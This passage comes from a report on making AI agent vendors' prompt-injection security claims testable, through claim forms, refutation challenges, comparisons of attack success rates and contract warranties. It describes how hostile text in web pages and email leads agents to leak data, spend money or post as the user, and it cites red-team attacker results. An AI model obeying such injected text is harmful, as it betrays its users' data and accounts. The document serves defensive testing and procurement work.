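In 2024, the FTC also challenged a claim about resisting attack, alleging that IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, lacked adequate evidence that its anti-spoofing technology could not be fooled by a photo or video. An agent vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection would be in a worse position because published research already contradicts that claim.

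These cases are a limited deterrent. The FTC brings few of them, and a first offence often ends in an order without a fine, although each later violation of the order can cost more than $50,000. Vague praise such as "industry-leading" usually goes unpunished because no test could prove it false. This gives vendors another reason to be vague, since a careless specific claim can be punished.

Buyers can correct this through the contract. Under the commercial code that nearly all US states apply to sales of goods, a seller's statement of fact can become a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, but general praise does not. Courts disagree about when software counts as goods, and many contracts exclude anything the seller said elsewhere. The buyer should therefore copy the security claim into the contract, including its version, attacker, threshold and expiry rules. For high-risk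 uses, AIUC recommends recording audit rights and the vendor's duty to announce changes as part of the evidence. The contract should also let the buyer test the product, and it should specify a remedy, such as a refund and the right to end the contract, if an agreed tester's results exceed the threshold.

European law imposes some duties on vendors even if they make no security claims. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with circumstances that could affect it. That comes close to requiring a bounded security claim. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and an ordinary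 email assistant is probably not one.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A buyer that wants to rely on Article 15 should confirm which date applies to the product.

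The Cyber Resilience Act applies more widely, to software and connected devices sold in the EU and the remote processing they need to work. It probably covers an assistant that comes as a desktop program or browser extension, but may not cover one that exists only as a website. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

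One of those requirements is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every current model follows some injected instructions, so a strict reading might keep most agents off the market. Regulators will more likely ask whether the vendor assessed the risk and reduced it enough for the product's intended use. A vendor could offer a dated test against a stated attacker as evidence.

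## A complete claim, field by field

A vendor that wants customers or regulators to accept its tests as evidence can state the whole claim in one form. The form below has 14 fields. Some entries could help an attacker or a competitor, so the vendor may show those details only to a verifier, an outside body that checks the form. The last column gives a reduced version for small vendors.

| Field | What the vendor states | What only the verifier need see | Short form |
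|---|---|---|---|
| Product and settings | Version, model, system prompt version, tools, safeguards, approval prompts, sales channel | Text of the system prompt; classifier thresholds | Yes |
| Surface | Where the agent works and how hostile content reaches it | Nothing | Yes |
| Assets and attacker's goals | What the attacker wants to steal, change or cause | Nothing | Yes |
| Attacker's access and budget | Live attempts, rehearsal, knowledge, view of responses, money | Nothing | Yes |
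| Assumptions and exclusions | Conditions taken as true; attacks outside the claim | Nothing | Yes |
| Attacks | Source, date, adaptivity, overlap with training | Attack texts | One line |
| Success and judge | What counts as success, who decides, and how often they err | Records of the runs | Success only |
| Results | Rates per attempt and per scenario, with a 95% interval; a file of counts for each scenario | Nothing | Per scenario |
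| Usefulness | Tasks completed with and without attacks | Nothing | Without attacks |
| Design guarantees | Property, trusted components, policy | Source code | If any |
| Outside testing | Testers, hours, findings, retest | Steps of attacks that still work | If any |
| Verifier | Who checked which fields, and who paid | Nothing | "None" is allowed |
| Date and expiry | Test dates; events that end the claim | Nothing | Yes |
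| Refutation condition | The test, its size, the result that sinks the claim, the vendor's response | Scenarios kept for challengers | Yes |

### The form filled in

Larkspur is an invented browser agent that shops, books and fills in forms for its user. Its vendor heads the form with one sentence:

> An outsider who writes on web pages can make Larkspur 4.1, at its default settings, cause one of four listed harms in at most 2% of browser scenarios, with 15 attempts on each.

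An independent registry holds 1,000 scenarios written to one published set of rules. The vendor tested its agent on 400 that the registry drew at random, and the registry keeps the other 600 sealed.

| Field | Entry for Larkspur 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Product and settings | Release of October 12, 2026, sold only as the vendor's browser extension. One dated model, no fallback; system prompt 22; reasoning on; memory off; injection classifier 7. Reads, clicks, types and submits forms on any site. The user confirms payments |
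| Surface | Web pages, in a browser logged in to mail, shopping and social sites. Hostile text arrives in reviews, comments, advertisements and whole pages |
| Assets and attacker's goals | Private data, money and accounts. Goals: send data to an outsider; spend or move money; change a password, recovery address or sharing setting; post or send a message as the user |
| Attacker's access and budget | 15 live attempts per scenario; rehearsal on an ordinary account, up to $25 per scenario; no copy of the system prompt; sees public pages and whatever reaches the attacker's own server |
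| Assumptions and exclusions | The user gives honest tasks, does not watch and approves every prompt. The browser is up to date. Excluded: false information, documents opened in the browser, users who attack their own agent |
| Attacks | An automated attacker revised each attack after seeing its result, starting from 300 attacks from an April 2026 contest. The vendor trained classifier 7 on earlier contests by the same organiser. The model's developer has not disclosed its training attacks |
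| Success and judge | The harm happens in a test account or data reaches the attacker's server. A program checks. Two people read all 11 successes and the most suspicious run from each of the 398 unbroken scenarios, and found no errors |
| Results | 11 of 6,000 attempts (0.18%). 2 of 400 scenarios (0.5%); 95% Wilson interval 0.1% to 1.8%. One scenario leaked private data (9 successes) and one posted a message (2). ASR at 5: 0.39% |
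| Usefulness | Completed 88% of tasks without attacks and 84% under attack. In 83.9% of attacked runs it completed the task and resisted |
| Design guarantees | No page text can make the agent read saved passwords or card numbers, or run a downloaded file. Trusted: the extension's tool software and the browser. Policy: customers cannot switch these blocks off |
| Outside testing | Two testers spent 160 hours on version 4.0 in September and found five attacks. Against 4.1, four failed in 20 runs each and the fifth worked in 1 of 20 |
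| Verifier | A laboratory that the registry chose, and paid from the vendor's fee, reran 40 scenarios and checked every field except the design guarantee |
| Date and expiry | Tested October 19 to November 6, 2026. Lapses February 6, 2027, or when the model, prompt, tools or safeguards change |
| Refutation condition | Six or more broken scenarios out of 131 fresh ones; for the design guarantee, one repeatable breach. The vendor then withdraws the refuted claim and repairs the product or publishes a weaker claim |

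The attacker broke 0.5% of the scenarios, but the vendor advertises 2%, just above the top of the interval. If the vendor had advertised 0.5%, and that were exactly the true rate, an attacker in a repeat test on 400 new scenarios would still exceed it about a third of the time by breaking three or more.

Even with no failures, a vendor needs to test at least 189 scenarios for the Wilson interval to support a bound as low as 2%.

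The 400 scenarios include 100 for each of the four goals. They exclude attempts to run a downloaded program because Larkspur's design blocks those. Adding 100 such scenarios would lower the measured rate to 0.4% without making any user safer.

### The test that would sink the claim

The vendor publishes the refutation condition in full beside the form:

> Any outsider may register a challenge while this claim is in force. The registry draws 131 sealed scenarios at random. The challenger may use any attack, known or new, against version 4.1 at its default settings, within the access and budget stated in the form. If the verifier's program finds a listed harm in six or more scenarios, the claim is false.

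Too many honest vendors would fail with a lower threshold. If the true rate is exactly 2%, a challenger will break 2.6 of the 131 scenarios on average, and will break three or more about 49% of the time.

For n scenarios and a true rate p, the chance of breaking at least c is:

> P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to c − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from n. A fair test should rarely reject a true claim, so this chance should be at most 5% when p is 2%. It should also usually detect a product three times as bad as claimed, so the chance should be at least 80% when p is 6%. The smallest test that meets both conditions has 131 scenarios and a threshold of six, which gives chances of 4.9% and 80.4%. A challenger who wants a 90% chance of detecting a product whose p is 6% needs 194 scenarios and a threshold of eight.

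| True share of scenarios broken | Chance that a 131-scenario challenge refutes "at most 2%" |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 43% |
| 6% | 80% |
| 10% | 99% |

A vendor whose product is well below the claimed maximum is very unlikely to lose a challenge. But a product at 4%, twice the claimed maximum, would still pass more than half of such challenges. The table's figures also depend on the challenger being as skilled as the attacker in the claim. A failed challenge by an amateur is therefore only weak evidence for the vendor, but a successful one is still full evidence against the claim.

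The challenge takes at most 1,965 attempts and $3,275 in rehearsal fees, plus the challenger's labour. A university group or a large customer could afford that. The challenger may not pick the scenarios, since anyone who searches long enough will find six weak ones. The registry publishes every challenge, including failed ones. Its sealed pool is large enough for four challenges. If Larkspur's true rate were exactly 2%, the chance that at least one of the four would refute the claim would be about 18%, so the vendor has good reason to leave a margin between its real rate and its advertised bound.

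Suppose a challenger breaks nine of the 131. Within two working days, the vendor marks the claim "refuted" wherever it appears and tells its customers. The challenger gives the vendor the attacks privately and waits 30 days before publishing them. The vendor can then repair the product, give it a new version number and run the full test again. If it can't repair the product, it can publish a weaker claim. Nine of 131 is 6.9%, with an interval of 3.7% to 12.5%, so the result would support a headline of "at most 13%". If the vendor disputes whether the challenger kept to the stated terms, the verifier decides. The vendor must also keep version 4.1 available until the claim lapses so that challengers can run the test.

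### What existing templates contribute

The closest model for this form is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria and a three-page template. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a whole point for meeting its fuller standard. This lets outsiders grade a report, and five people tried it on two real reports while STREAM was still in draft.

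STREAM's main contribution here is the refutation condition, which says developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one sample entry, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Larkspur's form goes further by letting outsiders run the deciding test. The column for confidential details also follows STREAM, which lets a developer withhold hazardous information if it gives that information to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the report.

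McCaslin and colleagues warn that their criteria are not sufficient for red-teaming. The criteria have no field for an attacker's budget. The nearest equivalent is "elicitation", meaning what the testers did to get the model's best performance. Model developers and agent vendors have a similar incentive to test weakly, because poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous and weak attacks make an agent look more secure.

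NIST's draft guidance is more general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as voluntary advice on testing language models and agents, useful to procurement staff as well as testers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who had tested 14 models, endorsed the draft's advice to publish results for individual test items, release transcripts and qualify claims. The file of counts for each scenario follows the same practice.

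The Princeton researchers also wanted reports to show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones, because a developer can more easily repair failures that recur. Nine of Larkspur's 11 failures came from a single scenario, which makes them easier to repair. The researchers recommended stating whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for a supervised agent but too low for an unsupervised one. Larkspur's form covers this under its assumptions.

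The NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued best practices in July that exclude red-team testing and agentic evaluations, the two things an agent security claim needs most. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers agents, but instead of a standard form it provides a four-stage method by which each organisation designs its own assessment. That would suit a buyer with unusual needs, but if two vendors each designed their own assessment, nobody could compare their figures.

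Researchers have also proposed templates specifically for agents. The fullest, in the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), covers the system, the threat model, the scenarios, thresholds for release, test results, and plans for monitoring the agent and rolling it back. The rollback conditions are worth borrowing because a customer needs to know when to switch the agent off, as well as when the vendor will withdraw its claim. The template has no expiry date or test open to outsiders. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists task performance, attack outcomes, the versions of the model and its surrounding software, permissions, computing budget and the exact trust boundary. It omits a description of the attacker, and the attack outcomes mean little without one.

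Vendors may not fill in any of these forms unless buyers insist. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to complete 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents from public sources. They found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents, and no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four companies offered substantive comments. A form still helps, because it shows buyers which information is missing.

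Paperwork may be part of the reason. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that forms people must fill in by hand have rarely been widely adopted, so they built software that assembles records from existing sources. They applied it to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Their system labels each score with a full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the subset and the metric. If the published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol had included such paths with the benchmark's version, readers could have seen at once that 20.0% and 27.0% came from different sets of attacks. An agent vendor should publish its form as a data file too, and have its testing software fill in the versions, dates and counts.

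### Objections to a standard form

Some of the form's public entries would save an attacker time, although the most useful material, such as the attack texts and the system prompt, stays with the verifier. Larkspur's exclusions, for instance, show that nobody tested documents opened in the browser, so an attacker might well start there. But customers need that entry too, so they know to keep the agent away from strangers' documents until the vendor has tested them. An attacker with an ordinary account could discover the weakness anyway, and a vendor that is afraid to publish an exclusion can test that surface first.

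A more serious problem is that a vendor might game the claim by choosing easy scenarios, or by running five tests and publishing only the best result. Drawing scenarios at random from a sealed pool, keeping a register of tests and bringing in outside challengers make both harder. NIST's new evaluation programme also uses data that developers have not seen, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will start with models that interpret images.

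Even with sealed scenarios, a vendor can fill in every field accurately for a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues admit that a report on a highly flawed evaluation can still meet STREAM. Chouldechova and colleagues give an absurd example of a precise but worthless definition, in which a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The best protection against definitions that merely suit the vendor is a shared threat profile written by other people. Even then, vendors will work hardest on the harms that the profile counts. Larkspur's vendor, for example, could halve its agent's rate of data leaks while the agent became easier to fool with false prices. The profile's owners should therefore revise the list of harms regularly, with one round of overlap between the old and new lists.

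The form also cannot cover attack methods that nobody has invented yet. The claim does cover any attack that someone can devise with $25 of rehearsal and 15 attempts, and a challenger may bring one that the vendor has never seen. The expiry date limits how long a buyer relies on an old result, but some buyers will still be harmed by new methods within those three months.

A formal proof can have the same limit. In Dongol's calendar example, the verdict of "secure" applies only to the one injection analysed, and a different injection could still leak a reset code. Vendors should state whether a design guarantee covers every possible text or only the injections they analysed. Larkspur's guarantee covers every text because ordinary software enforces it, whatever the model does.

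Reports of real incidents would show what the tests missed, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Until one exists, vendors could add a dated line to the form for each successful attack they learn about after the test.

### A short form for small vendors

Larkspur's test took 6,000 attempts and up to $10,000 in rehearsal fees, besides the wages of the people who checked the results. A company with three employees may be unable to pay for that. It can still publish a testable claim, and Reuel and colleagues designed their own records to be useful when only partly complete. Here is the short form for Fernway, another invented product:

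> Fernway 1.3 (release of November 9, 2026; default settings; sold only as our browser extension) books travel on sites where the user is logged in. An outsider who writes on those sites, with 15 attempts and $25 of rehearsal per scenario, can cause one of the registry's four standard harms in at most 8% of scenarios. Our staff ran a public automated attacker on 50 scenarios that the registry drew at random, and it caused none of these harms. When not under attack, Fernway completed 41 of the 50 tasks. We assume that users approve every prompt. We did not test advertisements, documents or false prices. Nobody outside the company has checked these results. We tested from November 16 to 20, 2026. The claim expires on February 20, 2027, or when we change the model, prompt, tools or safeguards. If a challenger causes one of the harms in eight or more of 50 fresh scenarios, the claim is false,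 and we would withdraw it and tell our customers.

The test needed 750 attempts and at most $1,250 in rehearsal fees. With no failures in 50 scenarios, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 7.1%, which the company rounds up to 8%. If the true rate were 8%, a challenger would wrongly refute the claim about 4% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, the same challenge would refute the claim about 81% of the time, but it would usually miss a rate only slightly above 8%.

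Fernway's higher bound is partly due to its smaller test, and the product may be as secure as Larkspur. A large customer that wants to find out could pay for 139 more scenarios on the same version before signing. If the attacker broke none of those, the vendor could lower its claim from 8% to 2%.

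## Comparing two vendors' claims as a buyer

Few vendors publish anything like Larkspur's form, so buyers usually have to compare claims with several fields missing. Suppose a firm of 200 people is choosing between two email assistants, one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each vendor quotes an attack success rate from its model developer's system card, 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures come from different tests, so the firm can't conclude from them that the second assistant is more than four times as secure.

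### The procedure

The firm can work through the claims in this order:

1. List the surfaces where the agent will work and the permissions it will have. This assistant will read mail from strangers, search old mail and send messages. It won't browse the web or run code.
2. Discard figures for other surfaces and settings.
3. Put the remaining figures in the same unit, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.
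4. Mark whatever cannot be aligned, and leave the gap visible instead of filling it with a guess.
5. Ask the vendors for the missing fields.
6. Test the remaining candidates with the firm's own tasks and permissions.

The second step can change which product looks better. Anthropic ran the stronger version of the Shade attacker on coding agents with extended reasoning on. Without injection probes, 19.47% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Claude Fable 5.1. With the probes on, the rates were 15.76% and 12.80%, so Fable 5.1 was slightly more resistant. Only the second pair of figures applies to a buyer whose product runs the probes.

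Under a strict reading of the second step, the firm should discard both email assistants' headline rates. An email assistant works mainly through tools, and both rates mix tool use with coding and computer use. The firm can reasonably keep the rates as weak evidence about the underlying models, as long as it notes this mismatch and asks each vendor for a rate on tool use alone.

### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5

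Both rates come from Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, which has an original and an enlarged version. The table also includes a later result for Opus 5 from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, July | Claude Opus 5, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success at 15 attempts | 8.5% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Attacks | 1,810 | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Scenarios | Not stated | 28 | 37 |
| Safeguards | On, but not described | No additional ones | Blocking classifiers on, injection safeguards off |

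Dividing 8.5 by 2.0 gives 4.25, but two differences in testing distort this ratio in opposite directions. Astra faced the enlarged set of attacks, which was harder for the models tested on both versions, so the ratio makes Astra look worse. Astra also had its safeguards on, while Opus 5 had none added, which makes Astra look better. The buyer can't tell from these two figures which effect is larger.

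Buyers can't reliably use GPT-5.6 Sol's results to compare Astra with Opus 5, even though Sol was tested on both versions. On the original version, Anthropic reported an attack success rate for Sol ten times that for Opus 5. On the enlarged version, OpenAI reported a rate for Sol 3.2 times that for Astra. Dividing ten by 3.2 suggests that attackers succeed about three times as often against Astra as against Opus 5. This calculation assumes that the new attacks raised every model's rate by the same factor, but they raised Sol's much less than Opus 5's.

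The September figure for Opus 5 gives a better comparison because Gray Swan ran both tests, and the sets of 1,804 and 1,810 attacks are nearly the same size and probably overlap almost completely. On these figures, attackers succeeded about 1.8 times as often against Astra. This still isn't a side-by-side test. Anthropic's chart of rival models doesn't include Astra because Anthropic published its card on September 1, two days before OpenAI released Astra.

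A gap of 3.7 percentage points is also small for a test of this size. If Astra faced the same 37 scenarios, the gap equals about 1.4 scenarios, so one or two that happened to suit attacks on Astra could account for all of it. The firm should ask both developers for the counts for each scenario, which would show whether that happened.

The evidence suggests only that, on a large set of attacks that people wrote for other models, Opus 5 resisted at least as well as Astra and probably somewhat better, even without Anthropic's injection safeguards. That is a reason to keep the Opus 5 assistant on the list, but a poor reason to pay much more for it.

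The result also depends on attacks written in advance. When the stronger Shade attacker targeted Opus 5 in coding, 90.93% of attempts succeeded without probes and 18.21% with them. In both cases, at least one attempt succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. OpenAI's card has no comparable figure for Astra, so the firm can't use the Shade figures to choose between the two.

The firm should also check which model it will get. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 at a lower running cost, so the vendor may well have switched to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The Anthropic system card supports this with similar or better results on every injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, which the launch page does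 not mention.

### From a rate to an expected loss

An attack success rate doesn't show how much money is at stake. A buyer can make a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers:

> Expected loss per year = items read × share that are hostile × success rate per attempt × loss per success

Suppose each of the firm's 200 employees receives 40 outside messages a day for 250 days, or 2 million messages a year. Assistant A fails on 0.5% of hostile messages and assistant B on 1%. An average successful attack costs the firm $50,000, of which $45,000 comes from confidential mail reaching outsiders. All these numbers are invented.

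The firm has little idea how many messages contain an injection, so the table uses three values for the hostile share. The last column shows assistant B after the firm has blocked it from sending mail to new addresses, which cuts the loss per successful attack to $5,000.

| Hostile share | Hostile messages a year | A, sends anywhere | B, sends anywhere | B, known addresses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
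| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | $500 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Losses from both assistants rise in proportion to the share of messages that are hostile, so A is always safer than B at the same permissions. But depending on that share, A's advantage is worth between $500 and $50,000 a year. Paying $20,000 a year more for A is worthwhile only if more than about one message in 25,000 is hostile. A better estimate of the hostile share would help the firm more than knowing whether B's true rate is 1% or 0.9%.

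The firm could start by searching its own mail archive for hidden text and for instructions addressed to an assistant. If it checked a random 300,000 messages and found no injections, the share of archived messages containing one was probably below 1 in 100,000. That limit would be useful, but the share could rise once the firm has an assistant, because strangers would then have more reason to send such messages.

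The success rate is also uncertain because it depends on the attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The buyer should therefore repeat the calculation with a rate ten times as high. If A and B still differ by a factor of two, the buyer may choose the same assistant as before but may give it fewer permissions.

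Expected losses also don't show how unevenly real losses arrive. With 20 hostile messages a year and independent outcomes, A has about a 10% chance of at least one theft in a year. The firm would probably lose nothing for several years and then $50,000 at once. It could lose far more, because an attacker can send the same working message to everyone. A small firm that could not survive such a loss should give it more weight than it has in the average.

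Restricting the assistant reduces expected loss more than buying the better model does. At every hostile share in the table, restricted B has a fifth of the expected loss of unrestricted A. But the restriction also means employees must send some messages themselves. If they do this 4,000 times a year and take 30 seconds each time, the firm loses about 33 hours, or $2,000 at $60 an hour. Including that cost, restricted B costs $3,000 at the middle hostile share, compared with $5,000 for unrestricted A. At the lowest share, the restriction costs more than it saves.

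Requiring an agent to ask the user first is a milder restriction, and OpenAI has measured its effect on ordinary mistakes. It tested models in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then repeated the test with a policy telling them when to get approval. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, nearly as low as the newer Astra's 6.8% without the policy. But it did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which were 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. The tests did not measure resistance to attacks, and a model can misapply a policy.

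### A small acceptance test

Before signing, the firm can test each assistant in accounts that contain invented mail and have the settings and permissions its employees will use. It should get each vendor's written consent first.

The firm can run a manageable test with 60 scenarios. Each pairs a different task from its employees' normal work with a harmful action, such as forwarding a client's file. A tester gets five attempts per scenario and may revise the message after seeing what the assistant did. A program checks the outgoing mail. At ten minutes an attempt, the 300 attempts take about 50 hours. The firm also runs all 60 tasks without attacks to see how many the assistant completes.

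A reasonable pass mark is at most two broken scenarios and at least 48 completed tasks. The table shows how often products of different quality would pass the security part, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the firm's work.

| True share of scenarios this tester can break | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 88% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 15% | 0.4% |

The test is good at eliminating bad products. It can't reliably separate a product at 2% from one at 5%, and buyers shouldn't use it to choose between two candidates that both pass. If two assistants are equally secure and the tester breaks them in two scenarios in total, both breaks will be against the same assistant half the time.

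A stronger attacker might also succeed in many scenarios where this tester failed. The test would miss delayed attacks through the assistant's memory unless the firm keeps some accounts running. It does not cover the version the vendor installs the following month. A firm that plans to let the assistant move money should hire specialists or insist on a design guarantee for payments.

### Wording for the tender and the contract

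A tender that asks "How do you protect against prompt injection?" will get a page of prose from every bidder. This version asks for something the firm can compare:

> For the version, settings and permissions you are offering us, in what share of scenarios did an outsider who could only send email cause private mail to leave the organisation within ten attempts? How many scenarios did you test, when, and with which safeguards in use? Who wrote the attacks, and could they revise them against this version? We also need the counts for each scenario. If you have not tested this, the answer should be "not tested". We cannot accept results for the underlying model as a substitute.

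The last two sentences matter most because, without them, a vendor that has tested nothing can send its model developer's system card, and the firm will again be comparing 8.5% with 2.0%. The firm should score "not tested" above an answer that avoids the question, because "not tested" shows what the acceptance test needs to cover.

The contract can then turn the tested standard into a warranty. A lawyer would need to adapt this draft to the local law and the rest of the agreement:

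> Until March 31, 2027, the Supplier warrants that an outsider with the access described in Schedule A can cause a harm listed in Schedule B in no more than 2% of scenarios, with five attempts on each. The warranty covers the Assistant in the settings listed in Schedule C. The Customer may have an agreed tester try 60 new scenarios, written to the rules in Schedule D. If the tester causes a listed harm in four or more, the Supplier is in breach. The Supplier then has 30 days to pass a new test, during which no fees are due. If it fails, the Customer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees. The Supplier will give ten working days' notice of any change to the model, system prompt, tools or safeguards, or notice within one day of an urgent security fix. The warranty applies to the changed version.

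The warranty allows one more broken scenario than the acceptance test. Before signing, the firm can reject a product on suspicion, and three breaks in 60 are enough for that, but accusing a vendor of breach requires stronger evidence. If the true rate is exactly 2%, four or more breaks occur about 3% of the time, so a vendor whose claim is true will rarely fail the warranty test. A product with a true rate of 10% would fail it about 86% of the time, but one at 5% would fail only about 35% of the time.

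Some vendors will refuse to guarantee any rate. The firm can still ask for notice of changes and the right to retest, and it can give the assistant fewer permissions because the vendor has promised less.

### Warning signs

Some phrases in vendor material should prompt a question before the buyer reads further.

| In the material | The problem | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 99% of attacks" | The attacks may be old, or the test may cover a filter alone | Which attacks, and how many still worked on the whole product? |
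| "Zero successful attacks" | The test may have been tiny | How many scenarios, and how many attempts on each? |
| "Five times safer" | The starting point is missing | What were the two rates? |
| One overall score | A strong surface can offset a weak one | What is the score for our surface? |
| No date or version | The product may have changed | Which version did you test, and when? |
| The model developer's results | Nobody may have tested the product itself | What did you test with your own prompt and tools? |

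A "percent blocked" figure can mislead buyers even when the test was recent and the attacker was strong. In the coding test with the newer Shade attacker and reasoning on, Anthropic's probes removed 80% of the successful attempts against Opus 5 but 19% of those against Sonnet 5. A vendor that sold the same filter for both models could truthfully advertise either percentage.

Dates matter because a security claim can become outdated within weeks. In July, The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 was nearly immune to injections in the company's own software. Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card appeared, Anthropic published the stronger attacker's coding results. The zero rate in the browser still held, but anyone who assumed the claim also covered coding would have been badly wrong.

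### Composite scores and rankings

Ratings such as AIRQ and RiskRubric reduce several kinds of risk to one score or rank. This saves a buyer time, but the buyer then relies on the rater's view of which risks matter.

In a typical example, the security vendor Reco rated Anthropic's Fable at an "overall risk score of 0.044 (low)", the second-safest result of any model it had tested. The score covers five risks, including following injected instructions, disclosing secrets, producing forbidden content and wasting resources. If such a score were a plain average, an agent that disclosed secrets in 20% of tests and passed everything else would score 0.04, the same as an agent that failed 4% of the tests for each risk. A law firm should strongly prefer the second agent, but it couldn't tell them apart by this score.

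Reco's description of its test also leaves the sample unclear. Reco lists ten agent snapshots, 99 scenarios and three surfaces, which would make 2,970 combinations, but reports 431 evaluations. A buyer would need to know which combinations Reco ran and whether other models were tested on the same ones.

Even a careful average can improve without any reduction in the harm that matters most to a particular buyer. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the approval policy lowered Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the rate of data leaks, which matters most to a firm with confidential mail, did not fall.

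Composite ratings are most useful at the start of a purchase, when a buyer needs to narrow 20 candidates to the four it has time to examine. A very poor rating is a fair reason to drop a product if the publisher tested something close to what the buyer will use. Small differences near the top are not a reason to choose one product over another, especially when the rating covers only the model and the buyer will add its own tools and permissions. If the publisher releases the scores that make up the rating, the buyer can discard the irrelevant ones and weight the rest by the losses it expects.
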